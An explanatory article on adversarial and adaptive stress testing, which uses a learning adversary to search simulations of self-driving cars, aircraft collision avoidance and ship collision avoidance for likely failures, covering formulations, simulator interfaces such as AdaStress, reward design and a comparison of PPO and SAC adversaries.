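# Adversarial stress testing: searching simulations for failures with an adversary that learns

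## What adversarial stress testing is and why it is used

Adversarial stress testing is a way of using simulation to find failures in an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or an aircraft's collision avoidance computer. A search algorithm, called the adversary, disturbs the system's simulated surroundings and uses the outcome of each simulation to choose the next disturbances. Engineers use it because a well-built system rarely fails, so nearly all the computing time in ordinary simulation goes to runs without a failure.

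*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a simple example at a pedestrian crossing. A simulated car starts 35 meters from the crossing at 11.2 meters per second, so it arrives in a little over three seconds unless it brakes. A pedestrian 2 meters away walks toward the road at 1 meter per second. An earlier study of the same situation, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), let the adversary set six numbers at every time step: the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions, and four errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. A run without a collision earned a penalty that grew with the final distance between car and pedestrian. Near misses therefore scored better than wide ones, and the adversary increasingly made the choices that led to them until the car and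 pedestrian collided.

One of those collisions exposed a fault in the car. Its driving program did not react to pedestrians until they stepped into the road, so the car could not respond in time to one who started farther back and walked almost straight ahead into the lane. Koren and colleagues already knew the program was unsafe and wanted to show that the search worked. Random simulation would probably have found this collision too, since the pedestrian did almost nothing unusual. When the pedestrian started closer to the road, a collision required the pedestrian to turn toward the oncoming car, which happens much less often by chance.

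The *system under test* is the car's driving program, which stays fixed during the search. The *environment* is everything else in the simulation, such as the pedestrian, the road and the sensors. A *disturbance* is a value that the adversary sets at a time step. Pedestrian movements and sensor noise are disturbances, and *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) also gives road friction and the trajectories of other cars as examples. A *run* is one simulation from start to end, and a *path* is the sequence of states and disturbances in a run.

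A *failure* is a state or path that violates a safety requirement, which the tester must define precisely before the search begins. The usual requirement for aircraft is that two planes never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment, so a single state can violate it. Other requirements apply to the whole path, such as requiring a vehicle to get within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the first 100 seconds.

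The last component is the *disturbance model*, a probability distribution that describes how likely each disturbance is in real operation. In the crossing study, each of the six numbers followed a bell curve centered on zero, so on average the pedestrian holds course and the sensors are right. Experts can write the model by hand, or engineers can fit it to recorded data.

### Why random simulation is slow

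Without an adversary, a tester can draw disturbances from the disturbance model, run the simulation, and repeat until a run fails. If one run in 100,000 fails, the first failure takes 100,000 runs to find on average, but the number varies widely. The chance of seeing no failure in 100,000 runs is about 37%, and a tester who wants a 95% chance of at least one failure needs about 300,000 runs. At ten seconds a run on a single computer, that takes about 35 days. The expected wait doubles each time engineers halve the failure rate, so the method is slowest for mature systems, which most need a final check.

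There are too many paths to try them all. Ten possible disturbances at each of 50 time steps give 10^50 paths, and a computer that tried a billion of them a second would need 10^41 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe (about 4 × 10^17 seconds). The number of paths is not by itself an argument against random simulation, because the number of runs it needs to find a failure depends on the total probability of the failing paths. But the number of paths does matter to a tester who wants one particular path, such as the most likely failure, because random simulation returns whichever failure happens to come up.

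An adversary can do better than random guessing only if the results of earlier runs help it choose later ones. In the crossing example, when a pedestrian misses the bumper by half a meter, the adversary can cause a collision by slightly changing the pedestrian's pace and keeping the rest of the path the same. If failures were scattered among the paths with no near misses around them, the adversary would have little to learn from and would do no better than random guessing.

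### Three tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides the field into three tasks. (A cyber-physical system is software that controls something physical over time.) In the survey's notation, **x** is the sequence of disturbances in a run, f(**x**) is the resulting sequence of states, and ψ is the safety requirement, written as the set of state sequences that satisfy it.

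*Falsification* is the search for any failure at all:

find **x** such that f(**x**) ∉ ψ

In falsification, a single counterexample is enough to show that a system can fail, but it may not be an interesting one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) that in many domains a failure is almost always reachable. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driving program to avoid it. A falsifier that returns this swerve has found a valid counterexample, but the engineers have nothing to fix.

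*Most-likely-failure analysis* therefore brings in the disturbance model:

maximize p(**x**) over all **x** such that f(**x**) ∉ ψ

The likelihood p(**x**) of a path is the product of the likelihoods of its disturbances, one factor per time step, so a path with one unlikely disturbance can be likelier than a path with thirty slightly unlikely ones. *Adaptive stress testing*, the best-known form of the method, searches for the likeliest path that ends in failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer see two uses for this path. It shows one way the system can fail, and its probability is an upper limit on the probability of any other failing path. The limit applies to each failing path separately, not to their total probability. If the likeliest failing path has a probability of one in a billion, and a million other paths fail with nearly the same probability, the system still fails about once in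 a thousand runs. The limit also holds only if the search found the likeliest failing path, and Koren and colleagues warn that the search can settle on a local maximum instead.

*Failure probability estimation* asks for that total:

P(failure) = E[1{f(**x**) ∉ ψ}]

The expression in braces is 1 if a run fails and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over disturbances drawn from the disturbance model, so the result is the probability of failure. Certification requires this probability, and estimating it is the task for which random simulation needs the most runs. If one run in 100,000 fails, estimating the probability with a standard error of 10% takes about 10 million runs. The share of an adversary's runs that fail cannot be used instead, because the adversary chose its disturbances to cause failures. Importance sampling can correct for this by reweighting those runs by their real likelihood.

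### Proof and simulation

None of the three tasks proves that a system is safe. Formal verification aims to do so by describing the system and its surroundings mathematically and showing that no possible behavior violates the requirement. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), testing checks the requirement for selected inputs and parameter values, while verification establishes it for all of them. Verification methods include model checking, which examines every state of the model, and theorem proving, which derives the requirement by logic. If a theorem prover fails to find a proof, it remains unknown whether the requirement holds.

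Methods that check every possible case are hard to apply to large systems. Researchers who applied model checking to ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing for airliners, had to analyze a simplified version of it. A proof about a simplified system can miss failures that involve the parts left out. Corso and colleagues note that methods which analyze a neural network's weights can verify small networks, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for them.

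Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make formal verification "vastly cheaper", because a language model can write the proof and a small, trusted program can reject it if it is wrong. His argument concerns software, where the code itself is what needs verifying. For the car at the crossing, somebody still has to supply a mathematical model of the sensors, the brakes and the pedestrian, and a proof holds only as far as that model is accurate.

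Verification is a *white-box* method, meaning that it uses knowledge of the system's internals. Adversarial stress testing is usually a *black-box* method, which feeds the system inputs and observes what comes out. Corso and colleagues also count a system as a black box when its design is known but too complex to reason about, so a large neural network qualifies even if all its weights are public. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) notes that only the system under test is strictly a black box, and that some problems require the tester to see inside the simulated environment.

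Because the method doesn't need access to a system's internals, a manufacturer can hand over a compiled program and keep its source code private. The Stanford AI Lab observes that this makes the method usable by outside organizations that assess safety for regulators. A search that finds no failures raises confidence in the system but doesn't prove that it has none, since covering a black box completely could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of runs.

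### The terms of reinforcement learning

Adaptive stress testing treats the adversary's search as a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Each basic term in reinforcement learning corresponds to something at the crossing.

The *state* is the situation at one time step. For one of their two search algorithms, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues described it by the position and velocity of the pedestrian relative to the car. The *action* is what the learner does next. Here the learner is the adversary, so an action is a disturbance, made up of the six numbers for acceleration and sensor error. The car's own braking and acceleration count as part of the simulation's response. After each step the adversary receives a *reward*. In the crossing study this was a small penalty for an unlikely disturbance,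 and at the end of the run it was zero if there was a collision or a very large penalty if there wasn't.

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that maps the state to an action, for example "if the car is close and the pedestrian is still on the curb, speed the pedestrian up". The *value* of a state is the total reward that the adversary can expect from there to the end of the run if it follows its policy:

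V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of moving to each possible next state s′, and the sum runs over those next states. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Lee and colleagues set it to 1 so that every disturbance counts equally toward the likelihood of the path, whenever it occurs.

An adversary that has learned to estimate value well can tell how promising a moment is without playing the run to its end. For example, halfway through one run, the pedestrian might be a step from the lane with the car ten meters away. An ordinary stride leads to a collision, so the value is close to zero, the best possible. Halfway through another run, the pedestrian might have reached the far sidewalk, where only an unlikely sprint back would cause a collision, so the value is very low.

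A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the transition probabilities T, and assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This assumption is easy to break by accident. The car at the crossing smooths its sensor readings over time, so its braking depends partly on past measurements, and a complete state would have to include the car's running estimates as well as the true positions. When the adversary cannot see the full state, the problem becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process. Sitorus and colleagues faced this when testing ship collision avoidance, because their simulator consisted of closed components that exposed only their inputs and outputs.

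### Origins and names

The method grew out of falsification by optimization. An early example is S-TaLiRo, a software tool that Annapureddy and colleagues described in 2011. These tools score each path by its robustness, the margin by which it satisfies the requirement, and use general-purpose optimizers to push the score below zero. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues contrasted their own aim with this kind of search, which ignores the fact that a path unfolds step by step. It also looks for the path with the lowest robustness, when an engineer may care more about the most likely failure.

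*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the alternative, which treats the search as a sequence of decisions. In tests on a prototype of ACAS X, the method found more near collisions than random simulation did in the same computing time. The crossing study then applied the method to cars and added an adversary built on a neural network. Corso and colleagues published the journal version of their survey in 2021. A later textbook, *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), covers falsification and failure probability estimation alongside formal methods.

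The terms "adversarial stress testing" and "adaptive stress testing" overlap. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines stress testing as provoking failures to judge how robust a system is. "Adversarial" describes the purpose of the disturbances, and "adaptive" describes how the search adjusts to results as it runs. Adaptive stress testing is both. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, summarize it as a framework that generates adversarial environments to find the most likely failures. Adversarial stress testing is the wider term, since an adversary can learn from its runs without using reinforcement learning or taking the likelihood of a failure into account. A survey of traffic simulation, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), accordingly places adaptive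 stress testing under "optimization-based adversarial search", along with tools such as AV-FUZZER, which uses a genetic algorithm to generate new driving scenarios from earlier ones.

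## What the adversary observes and what it can change

Every run repeats one short cycle. The system under test takes in sensor readings and acts, the adversary sets a disturbance, and the environment moves forward by one time step and produces new readings. Lee and colleagues describe the system's part of the cycle with this equation:

μₜ₊₁, aₜ = ℳ(o₀, …, oₜ)

Here ℳ is the system under test. It uses all the readings so far, o₀ to oₜ, to compute an action aₜ and to update its internal state μ. At the pedestrian crossing, aₜ is how hard the car brakes or accelerates, and μ includes the car's running estimate of the pedestrian's position. The environment, ℰ, has its own equation:

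zₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁ = ℰ(a₀, …, aₜ, x₀, …, xₜ)

The environment's next state z and the system's next reading depend on everything the system has done and every disturbance x the adversary has set. The simulator's full state s consists of μ and z.

In a made-up example, a step lasts a tenth of a second and begins with the pedestrian 1 meter from the lane, walking toward it at 1 meter per second. The car measures this correctly and doesn't brake. The adversary then makes the pedestrian accelerate at 0.5 meters per second squared and adds an error of 0.3 meters to the next position measurement. The environment moves the pedestrian to about 0.9 meters from the lane and the car 1.1 meters closer to the crossing. It gives the car a reading of 1.2 meters, which wrongly indicates that the pedestrian has moved away from the lane.

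A disturbance first appears in the system's next reading, one step later. A large disturbance in the last step before impact therefore leaves the system no time to respond, as when an oncoming car swerves just before a collision.

In many simulators the next step depends only on the latest values, and the equations become shorter:

μₜ₊₁, aₜ = ℳ(μₜ, oₜ)

zₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁ = ℰ(zₜ, aₜ, xₜ)

In this form, the current state contains everything that matters for the future, as a Markov decision process requires. An adversary benefits from this only if it can observe that state. If the system's internal state is hidden, the tester must use the longer equations, in which the next action depends on the whole history.

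In this loop, "observation" can mean what the system senses of its surroundings or what the simulator makes available to the adversary. Either the system or the adversary can have information that the other lacks. At the crossing, the adversary knew the pedestrian's true position, while the car had only a noisy measurement. In Lee and colleagues' tests of ACAS X, the collision avoidance computer received the distance, bearing and relative altitude of the other aircraft at every step, and the adversary received none of them.

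### What the adversary can disturb

Disturbances can enter the loop at several places. A sensor error changes only what the system measures, while the movements of other agents, such as pedestrians, cars and ships, change the world itself. Wind, sea currents and road friction affect the results of the system's actions. Disturbances can also come from the people who operate the system. In the ACAS X tests, the adversary controlled the pilots of the aircraft the system was meant to protect. When the system under test is a language model, the disturbance can be text.

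Corso and colleagues assume that the system and environment are fixed, so only the disturbances affect what happens. The same disturbances always lead to the same path, which makes a failure reproducible. If the simulator also contains randomness that the adversary doesn't control, a sequence of disturbances can cause a collision in one run and none in the next. Reinforcement learning can still work, but the list of disturbances no longer completely specifies the failure.

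Lee and colleagues fixed many elements of the ACAS X tests. They drew the aircraft's starting positions from a statistical model of US air traffic and kept them unchanged throughout a search. The sensors had no noise, and the aircraft responded to the controls in a fixed way. Pilots always obeyed the system's instructions, five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when the system had given no instruction. Once an instruction was active, the pilot's climb or descent followed it, and the adversary controlled only airspeed and turning.

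### Failures that the search cannot reach

A search can find only failures that its disturbances can cause. Lee and colleagues write that nobody can completely eliminate the risk of a near collision, partly because of sensor noise and pilot delay. But their simulation had noiseless sensors and fixed delays, so no amount of searching could have found a near collision caused by a wrong altitude reading or by a pilot who took eight seconds to react. They suggested that random models of sensors, aircraft dynamics and pilot response could be added later.

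The disturbance model also limits what the adversary can change. NASA's *AdaStress*, a software package for adaptive stress testing, includes an example in which each vehicle's disturbance follows a bell curve cut off at a lower and an upper bound. The cut-off makes values outside the bounds impossible, rather than just very unlikely, as they would be under a full bell curve. The time step also restricts the disturbances, because one that stays constant for a whole second cannot represent a vibration that repeats several times a second. Corso and colleagues describe a method that addresses this by searching for a good time resolution along with the disturbances.

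Lee and colleagues also assume that disturbances at different times are independent, which can make a likely failure appear very improbable. If a sensor error has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring at each step, independence gives ten errors in a row a probability of 1 in 10^20. But a real sensor that gets stuck can produce all ten from a single fault, which may be far more common. The search can still reach this failure, but it will assign it a probability close to zero.

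Giving the adversary more control lets it reach more failures, some of which may be unrealistic. In a 2022 study of collision avoidance on an autonomous ferry, the adversary set another vessel's accelerations at short, regular intervals and found paths that led to collisions. Sitorus and colleagues object that such paths can be jerky, with the other vessel continuously steering at the ship under test. An earlier version of their own method therefore let the adversary set only a few waypoints for one other ship. The resulting paths were smoother, but the adversary found only near collisions.

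### Full access to the state

With full access, the adversary sees the whole simulator state s at every step and uses it to choose the disturbance. The tester passes a state and a disturbance into the simulator and gets the next state back, so the search can continue from any state it has reached. For example, if the pedestrian has just sped up and the car's running estimate of the pedestrian's speed hasn't caught up, an adversary that sees both the actual and estimated speeds can learn to exploit the delay.

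Some search methods depend on this access. Path-planning algorithms, for example, build a tree of simulator states and branch off from the promising ones. Most reinforcement learning methods also choose disturbances according to the state. A general-purpose optimizer needs only a single number measuring how safe each run was. But it proposes a complete sequence of disturbances for each run, so it has to search the space of complete sequences, which according to Corso and colleagues grows exponentially with the length of the run.

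Full access requires mainly engineering work from the tester. A large simulator usually consists of many modules that each keep their own internal variables, and the tester has to be able to collect and restore them all. The manufacturer has to disclose μ, the internal variables of the product under test, because s includes them. If the manufacturer withholds μ and shares only the state of the environment, the adversary has only partial observations.

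### Random seeds in place of disturbances

Lee and colleagues could not access the internal state of ACAS X because the Federal Aviation Administration had given them a compiled program that kept its variables hidden between calls. So they used the simulator's pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is determined by a starting number called the seed. The adversary picks a seed at each step, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. The same seed in the same state always produces the same disturbance.

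A *seed-action simulator* needs only three functions. Initialize puts the simulator in its starting state. Step takes a seed, uses it to draw the disturbance, and moves the simulation forward. It returns the likelihood of the disturbance, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance, and the search calculates its reward from these three values. IsTerminal checks whether the run has ended, either in a failure or because time ran out.

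To return to an earlier state, the adversary restarts the simulator and repeats the same seeds, because the simulator has no function for going back. In an invented example, a pedestrian starts 3 meters from the lane and takes one stride per second. Each stride is 1 meter plus a disturbance, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters. The car arrives after the third stride and hits the pedestrian if they are in the lane. The table shows two runs, and the second replays the beginning of the first.

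| Call | Disturbance (hidden) | Distance from lane (hidden) | Likelihood returned | Failure returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialize | – | 3.0 m | – | – |
| Step(17) | +0.2 m | 1.8 m | 0.74 | no |
| Step(4) | −0.4 m | 1.2 m | 0.58 | no |
| Step(91) | −0.3 m | 0.5 m | 0.67 | no |
| Initialize | – | 3.0 m | – | – |
| Step(17) | +0.2 m | 1.8 m | 0.74 | no |
| Step(4) | −0.4 m | 1.2 m | 0.58 | no |
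| Step(58) | +0.6 m | in the lane | 0.39 | yes |

The first run ends in a near miss. To try a different third stride, the adversary calls Initialize, repeats seeds 17 and 4, and then picks a new seed. The replay also restores every hidden variable, including the car's running estimates. For the search, the list [17, 4] therefore serves as a name for the state after two strides. The result of the search is the list [17, 4, 58], and anyone with the simulator can replay it to watch the collision. (Step also returns the miss distance, which the table leaves out. In an example this small it would give away the pedestrian's position, but in a simulator with hundreds of variables one distance reveals little.)

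Seeds carry less information than disturbances. Seeds 58 and 59 produce unrelated disturbances, so the adversary can't make a pedestrian walk slightly faster by choosing a slightly higher seed. It can still keep the start of a promising path exactly the same and redraw the rest. Rare disturbances are also hard to obtain by choosing seeds. If a collision requires a sensor error that happens once in a million steps, only about one seed in a million produces it, but an adversary that sets the disturbance directly can choose that error.

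Replaying also takes computing time. The simulator must repeat the first 40 steps of a 50-step run to try a new ending from step 40, so 80% of its steps go to replaying. This adds no computing time to the tree search that Lee and colleagues used, because it plays each run from the beginning anyway.

The method also requires every random element in the simulator to depend on the seed. For example, if the timing of messages between parallel components affects the outcome, the same seeds can lead to different states. Corso and colleagues note that exact replay can be difficult for some simulators.

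The manufacturer can keep the program's source code, internal variables and even the disturbance values secret. In the tests, ACAS X had the same inputs and outputs as TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace, so Lee and colleagues could swap the two without changing the rest of the simulator.

### How AdaStress divides the information

AdaStress turns these ideas into a set of functions that the owner of a simulation has to write. It offers a black-box interface, in which the search sets random seeds, and a gray-box interface, in which the search can observe and set the environment's random variables.

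| Function | Black-box simulation | Gray-box simulation |
|---|---|---|
| reset! | returns to the start | returns to the start |
| environment | not available | lists each random variable and its distribution |
| step! | draws its own disturbances and returns their log probability | receives disturbance values and moves one step |
| isterminal | reports whether the run is over | same |
| isevent | reports whether the system has failed | same |
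| distance | returns the distance to failure | same |
| observe | optional: returns an observation | optional: returns an observation |

The two interfaces differ in whether AdaStress or the simulation calculates the likelihood of a disturbance. A gray-box simulation might declare a variable "wind" that follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. AdaStress calculates the likelihood from that curve, and the tester can check whether the assumed wind is realistic. A black-box simulation returns only the likelihood, so an outside assessor has to trust the manufacturer's disturbance model. The assessor also has to trust that isevent reports every failure.

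In AdaStress, the adversary can set disturbances without seeing the state, because `observe` is optional in both interfaces. Without it, the package can still search for individual failures and return each one as a list of actions to replay. Learning a policy, however, requires `observe`. With a policy, the tester can produce failures from many starting positions, while the package's other searches typically begin every run from the same one.

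For stricter secrecy, the simulation and the search can run as separate programs that exchange messages over a network. According to NASA, one purpose of this separation is to limit the information that reaches the tester. The manufacturer can keep the simulation on its own computers and send back only what the search needs.

A tester who has a copy of the environment's code could work out which disturbance each seed produces. To prevent this, AdaStress lets the owner of the simulation combine every seed with a private password before using it. The tester can then deliver a list of seeds that makes the product fail without knowing what happened in the run, and the manufacturer replays the list to see what happened.

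A similar package from Stanford requires nearly the same functions. Moss (2021), in *POMDPStressTesting.jl*, lists five: initialize!, evaluate!, distance, isevent and isterminal. According to the package's documentation, *Library/Interface*, the search uses seeds by default and switches to actual disturbance values if the user writes a version of evaluate! that accepts them. The two packages use the same terms differently. In the Stanford package, "black box" refers to the system under test and "gray box" to the simulated environment around it, so both apply to the same test. NASA warns that code written for one package will not work with the other without changes.

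### Partial observations and memory

When the adversary observes only part of the simulator state, different states can look the same. For example, two ships can have the same position, heading and speed while one is holding its course and the other is turning. If the rate of turn is hidden, a policy that uses only the current observation has to treat both ships alike, although the best disturbance may differ.

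Past observations can help to tell them apart. Sitorus and colleagues write the history up to time t as

hₜ = ⟨a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ⟩

where a and o are now the adversary's own actions and observations. The history gets longer with every step, so it is an awkward input for a policy. One way to condense it is a *belief state*, b(s) = Pr(s | h), which gives the probability of each possible simulator state in light of the history. For the two ships, the belief might be 90% "turning" if the last few headings had been changing steadily.

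Calculating exact beliefs requires a model of the simulator, which a black-box tester doesn't have. A *recurrent neural network* can learn a substitute for these beliefs. It carries a fixed-size list of numbers from one step to the next and updates it with each new input, so the list summarizes the past. The usual type for this task is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which learns what to add to the list and what to discard.

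*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* describes an extreme case, an adversary that has a memory but receives no observations during the run. It sets real disturbance values for the pedestrian crossing, and its only input is its own previous disturbance. That can be enough, because in a simulator without other randomness the starting state and the past disturbances determine the current state. Out of 32 starting positions, this adversary found collisions from 30, a network that saw the simulator state found them from 29, and a tree search found them from 21. Hiding the state did no visible harm in this small problem, although a difference of one starting position is too small to favor either network.

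Another version also received the starting positions and speeds as input, so one network could learn to handle all of them. The experiment divided the starting conditions into 32 regions, and this version found a collision in each. The most likely collision did not begin from any of the 32 positions that the other searches used, so those searches could not have found it with their starts held fixed.

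An adversary that drives another vehicle can also have partial observations. In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025), a vehicle with a learned policy receives incomplete, noisy observations and interferes with the car under test. The policy, π(aₜ | oₜ), depends on the current observation and not on an explicit history, so an adversary in a partially observable problem does not necessarily have a memory.

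### Testing a ship's collision avoidance system

Sitorus and colleagues tested whether memory helps in a simulator built from sealed components. The system under test was a collision avoidance program on a simulated ship, called the own ship. The adversary controlled two other vessels, the target ships.

The simulator used *co-simulation*, in which separately built models run side by side and exchange values at set times. One component calculated the hull's motion, and others handled the engine, rudder, autopilot, wind and current. Each was a Functional Mock-up Unit, a standard package containing a compiled model and a description of its inputs and outputs. Companies can contribute these units to a joint simulation without revealing how they work.

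The collision avoidance unit sat between the autopilot and the ship's controls. Normally it passed on the autopilot's throttle and rudder commands. If another ship was on course to come too close, it cut the throttle to half and made a fixed turn to starboard (right). It could respond to only one ship at a time, the one with the highest risk score. Sitorus and colleagues knew about this weakness beforehand and designed the test with two target ships to exploit it.

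The adversary steered the two target ships by choosing their waypoints. Whenever a ship came within 300 meters of its waypoint, the adversary chose the direction and length of the next leg, with a maximum turn of 30 degrees. Each ship could receive up to five new waypoints, so a run involved at most ten decisions. The ships usually reached their waypoints at different times, but the policy always produced numbers for both. A row of ones and zeros in the observation showed which ship was ready for a new waypoint, and the simulator ignored the numbers for the other.

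At each decision the adversary observed the own ship's position, heading, speed and distance from its planned route, along with the position and speed of each target ship. It also saw the throttle and rudder commands before and after the collision avoidance unit changed them. It did not observe the wind, the current, the own ship's rate of turn or the unit's internal calculations. The unit's manufacturer could therefore keep its algorithm secret but would reveal how the unit responds in each situation.

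Sitorus and colleagues trained policies with three methods. The first was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The second was recurrent PPO, which adds an LSTM memory. The third was soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards varied behavior and was used here without memory. They trained each policy on 100 traffic situations for 10 million decisions and repeated the training five times per method. The score is the percentage of those situations in which the policy caused a collision with the own ship.

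| Training run | PPO with memory | PPO without memory | SAC without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 58 | 54 |
| 2 | 64 | 68 | 57 |
| 3 | 65 | 66 | 51 |
| 4 | 68 | 63 | 43 |
| 5 | 69 | 71 | 54 |
| Mean | 66.8 | 65.2 | 51.8 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

Sitorus and colleagues conclude that memory appears to help with the limited observations, but the averages give little support for this. The two PPO versions differ by 1.6 points on average, while the scores of PPO without memory range from 58 to 71 and include the best single result. The scores with memory were closer together, which would be useful in practice, but with five runs per method this too could be chance. SAC did clearly worse, but it differs from recurrent PPO in both learning algorithm and memory, so its result is weak evidence about the value of memory.

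The network may have had little to remember. The observation already covered most of what determines whether two ships will meet, and runs that ended in a collision took fewer than six decisions on average with either PPO version. A simulator that leaves more out of the observation, or requires more decisions per run, would be a harder test.

The study also lacks a comparison with random waypoints. Its traffic situations put the ships on courses that meet or overlap, the reward guided the target ships toward interception, and the collision avoidance unit had a known weakness. Some of the collisions might have happened without any learning. The score of 67% means that the trained adversary can usually cause a collision in these situations, but we can't tell how much of that success came from training.

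The limits on the target ships mattered in individual situations. In one, no method found a collision because one target ship was too far away and the other was too slow to intercept. In another, the own ship was much faster than both target ships. The two PPO policies compared there kept the target ships on fairly straight courses and did not cause a collision. The SAC policy caused one by taking a target ship on a wide approach with a sharp final turn. SAC thus found a failure that both PPO policies missed, although its average score was lower.

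Training took an average of 5.4 days for PPO with memory, 6.0 days for PPO without memory, and 7.1 days for SAC, each on 64 processor cores. Sitorus and colleagues accepted these training times because they wanted a reusable policy. Replaying a history, as the seed method does, works for a single search but doesn't directly produce a policy that applies to new situations.

They tested reuse by replacing the collision avoidance unit with a version that turned to port (left) instead of starboard (right). The component interface made this easy because only that unit had to change. The trained policy with memory had caused collisions in 68 of the 100 situations against the original version, but caused them in 19 against the new one. The team then trained it for another 10 million decisions, with each run using one of the two versions at random. After that, it caused collisions in 55% of situations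 against either version.

The higher score after retraining shows that much of the drop occurred because the adversary had learned to exploit the old behavior. A tester who had stopped after the exchange might have concluded that turning to port made the ship much safer. Comparing two versions of a product fairly therefore requires training an adversary against each, which in this simulator takes several more days of computing for every new version.

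## How each simulation is scored

The score of a run has to put failures above runs without a failure, and likely failures above unlikely ones. In adaptive stress testing, the score is the sum of the rewards that the adversary collects during the run. Lee and colleagues define the reward in three cases:

R(s, x) = R_E, if the run ends in a failure

R(s, x) = −d, if the run ends without a failure

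R(s, x) = log p(x | s), at every earlier step

R_E is a fixed reward of zero or more, d is the miss distance, and p(x | s) is the likelihood of disturbance x in state s under the disturbance model. A run that fails therefore scores Σ log p(x | s) + R_E, and a run without a failure scores Σ log p(x | s) − d.

The likelihood of a path is a product with one factor per step, but reinforcement learning maximizes a sum. The logarithm bridges the gap, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. It is also monotonic, meaning that a larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the sum puts paths in the same order as their likelihoods. Adding R_E doesn't disturb that order, since it is the same for every failing path. (Lee and colleagues credit this step to the convexity of the logarithm. The logarithm is in fact concave, and the argument needs only monotonicity.)

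R_E is the same for every failure, so severity doesn't affect the score. The adversary gets the same R_E whether the car brushes a pedestrian's sleeve or hits the pedestrian at full speed. After the first failure, the search tries to find a more likely one, regardless of severity.

### How large the failure reward must be

Suppose a run has three steps, and at each step the adversary sets one sensor error that follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). An error of size x then has a log-likelihood of −0.92 − x²/2.

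| Sensor errors | Outcome | Log-likelihood | Score if R_E = 0 | Score if R_E = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | crash | −4.26 | −4.26 | 5.74 |
| 3, 0, 0 | crash | −7.26 | −7.26 | 2.74 |
| 0, 0, 0 | misses by 0.5 | −2.76 | −3.26 | −3.26 |

Three moderate errors are about 20 times as likely as one large error followed by two zeros, so the crash with the moderate errors scores higher. But if R_E is 0, the harmless run scores higher than both crashes, and the adversary learns not to disturb the car. If R_E is 10, both crashes score higher than the harmless run.

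In general, a failing path **x** outscores a harmless path **y** with miss distance d if

R_E + d > log p(**y**) − log p(**x**)

The most likely failure gets the best score only if this condition holds for it against every harmless path. In the example, any R_E above 1 is enough. The less likely crash needs an R_E above 4 to outscore the harmless run, so with an R_E of 2, a search that found that crash first would rank it below the harmless run. If the disturbances follow an unbounded bell curve, a failure can be arbitrarily unlikely, so no finite R_E ranks every possible failure above the harmless paths.

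The required R_E also grows with the length of the run. If a crash needs each of six disturbances to be one standard deviation from its mean at each of 50 steps, its log-likelihood is 150 lower than that of a run without disturbances, so an R_E of 10 would be far too small.

In the crossing study, Koren and colleagues made the penalty for ending without a collision much larger than the penalties for disturbances. A collision counted for 0 points, and a run without one lost 10,000 points plus 1,000 for every meter between car and pedestrian at the end. (Penalizing runs without a collision has the same effect as rewarding collisions, because only the difference between the two outcomes matters.) In the collisions they found, the disturbance penalties totaled between 1.7 and 161 points per run. Moving the pedestrian one meter closer raised the score by more than any of those totals, so until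 the first collision the search was guided almost entirely by distance.

The crossing study also replaced the log-likelihood with −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from its expected value. An undisturbed step then has no penalty. With the log-likelihood, the same step has a penalty of 0.92 in the example above, which favors crashes that happen early. But the substitute doesn't always preserve the order of likelihoods. In the example, the three moderate errors would have a total penalty of 2.08 and the single large error a penalty of 1.39, so the less likely crash would score higher. A search with this reward can therefore return a path with one large disturbance when a likelier path with several moderate ones exists.

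### Miss distance

Without a miss distance, the scores of harmless runs would differ only by likelihood, and the run with no disturbances would score highest. The miss distance gives the adversary an incentive to keep disturbing the system before it has found a failure. Lee and colleagues write that a suitable miss distance can greatly speed up the search, and that a large constant penalty can replace it if none exists.

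The tester has to decide when to measure the distance. The crossing study measured it at the end of the run, while Lee and colleagues used the closest approach between two aircraft. If a pedestrian passes 30 centimeters behind a car and both keep moving, they may be 20 meters apart when the run ends. Scoring the run by its final distance would treat this near miss as a wide one, while using the closest approach would give the correct figure of 30 centimeters.

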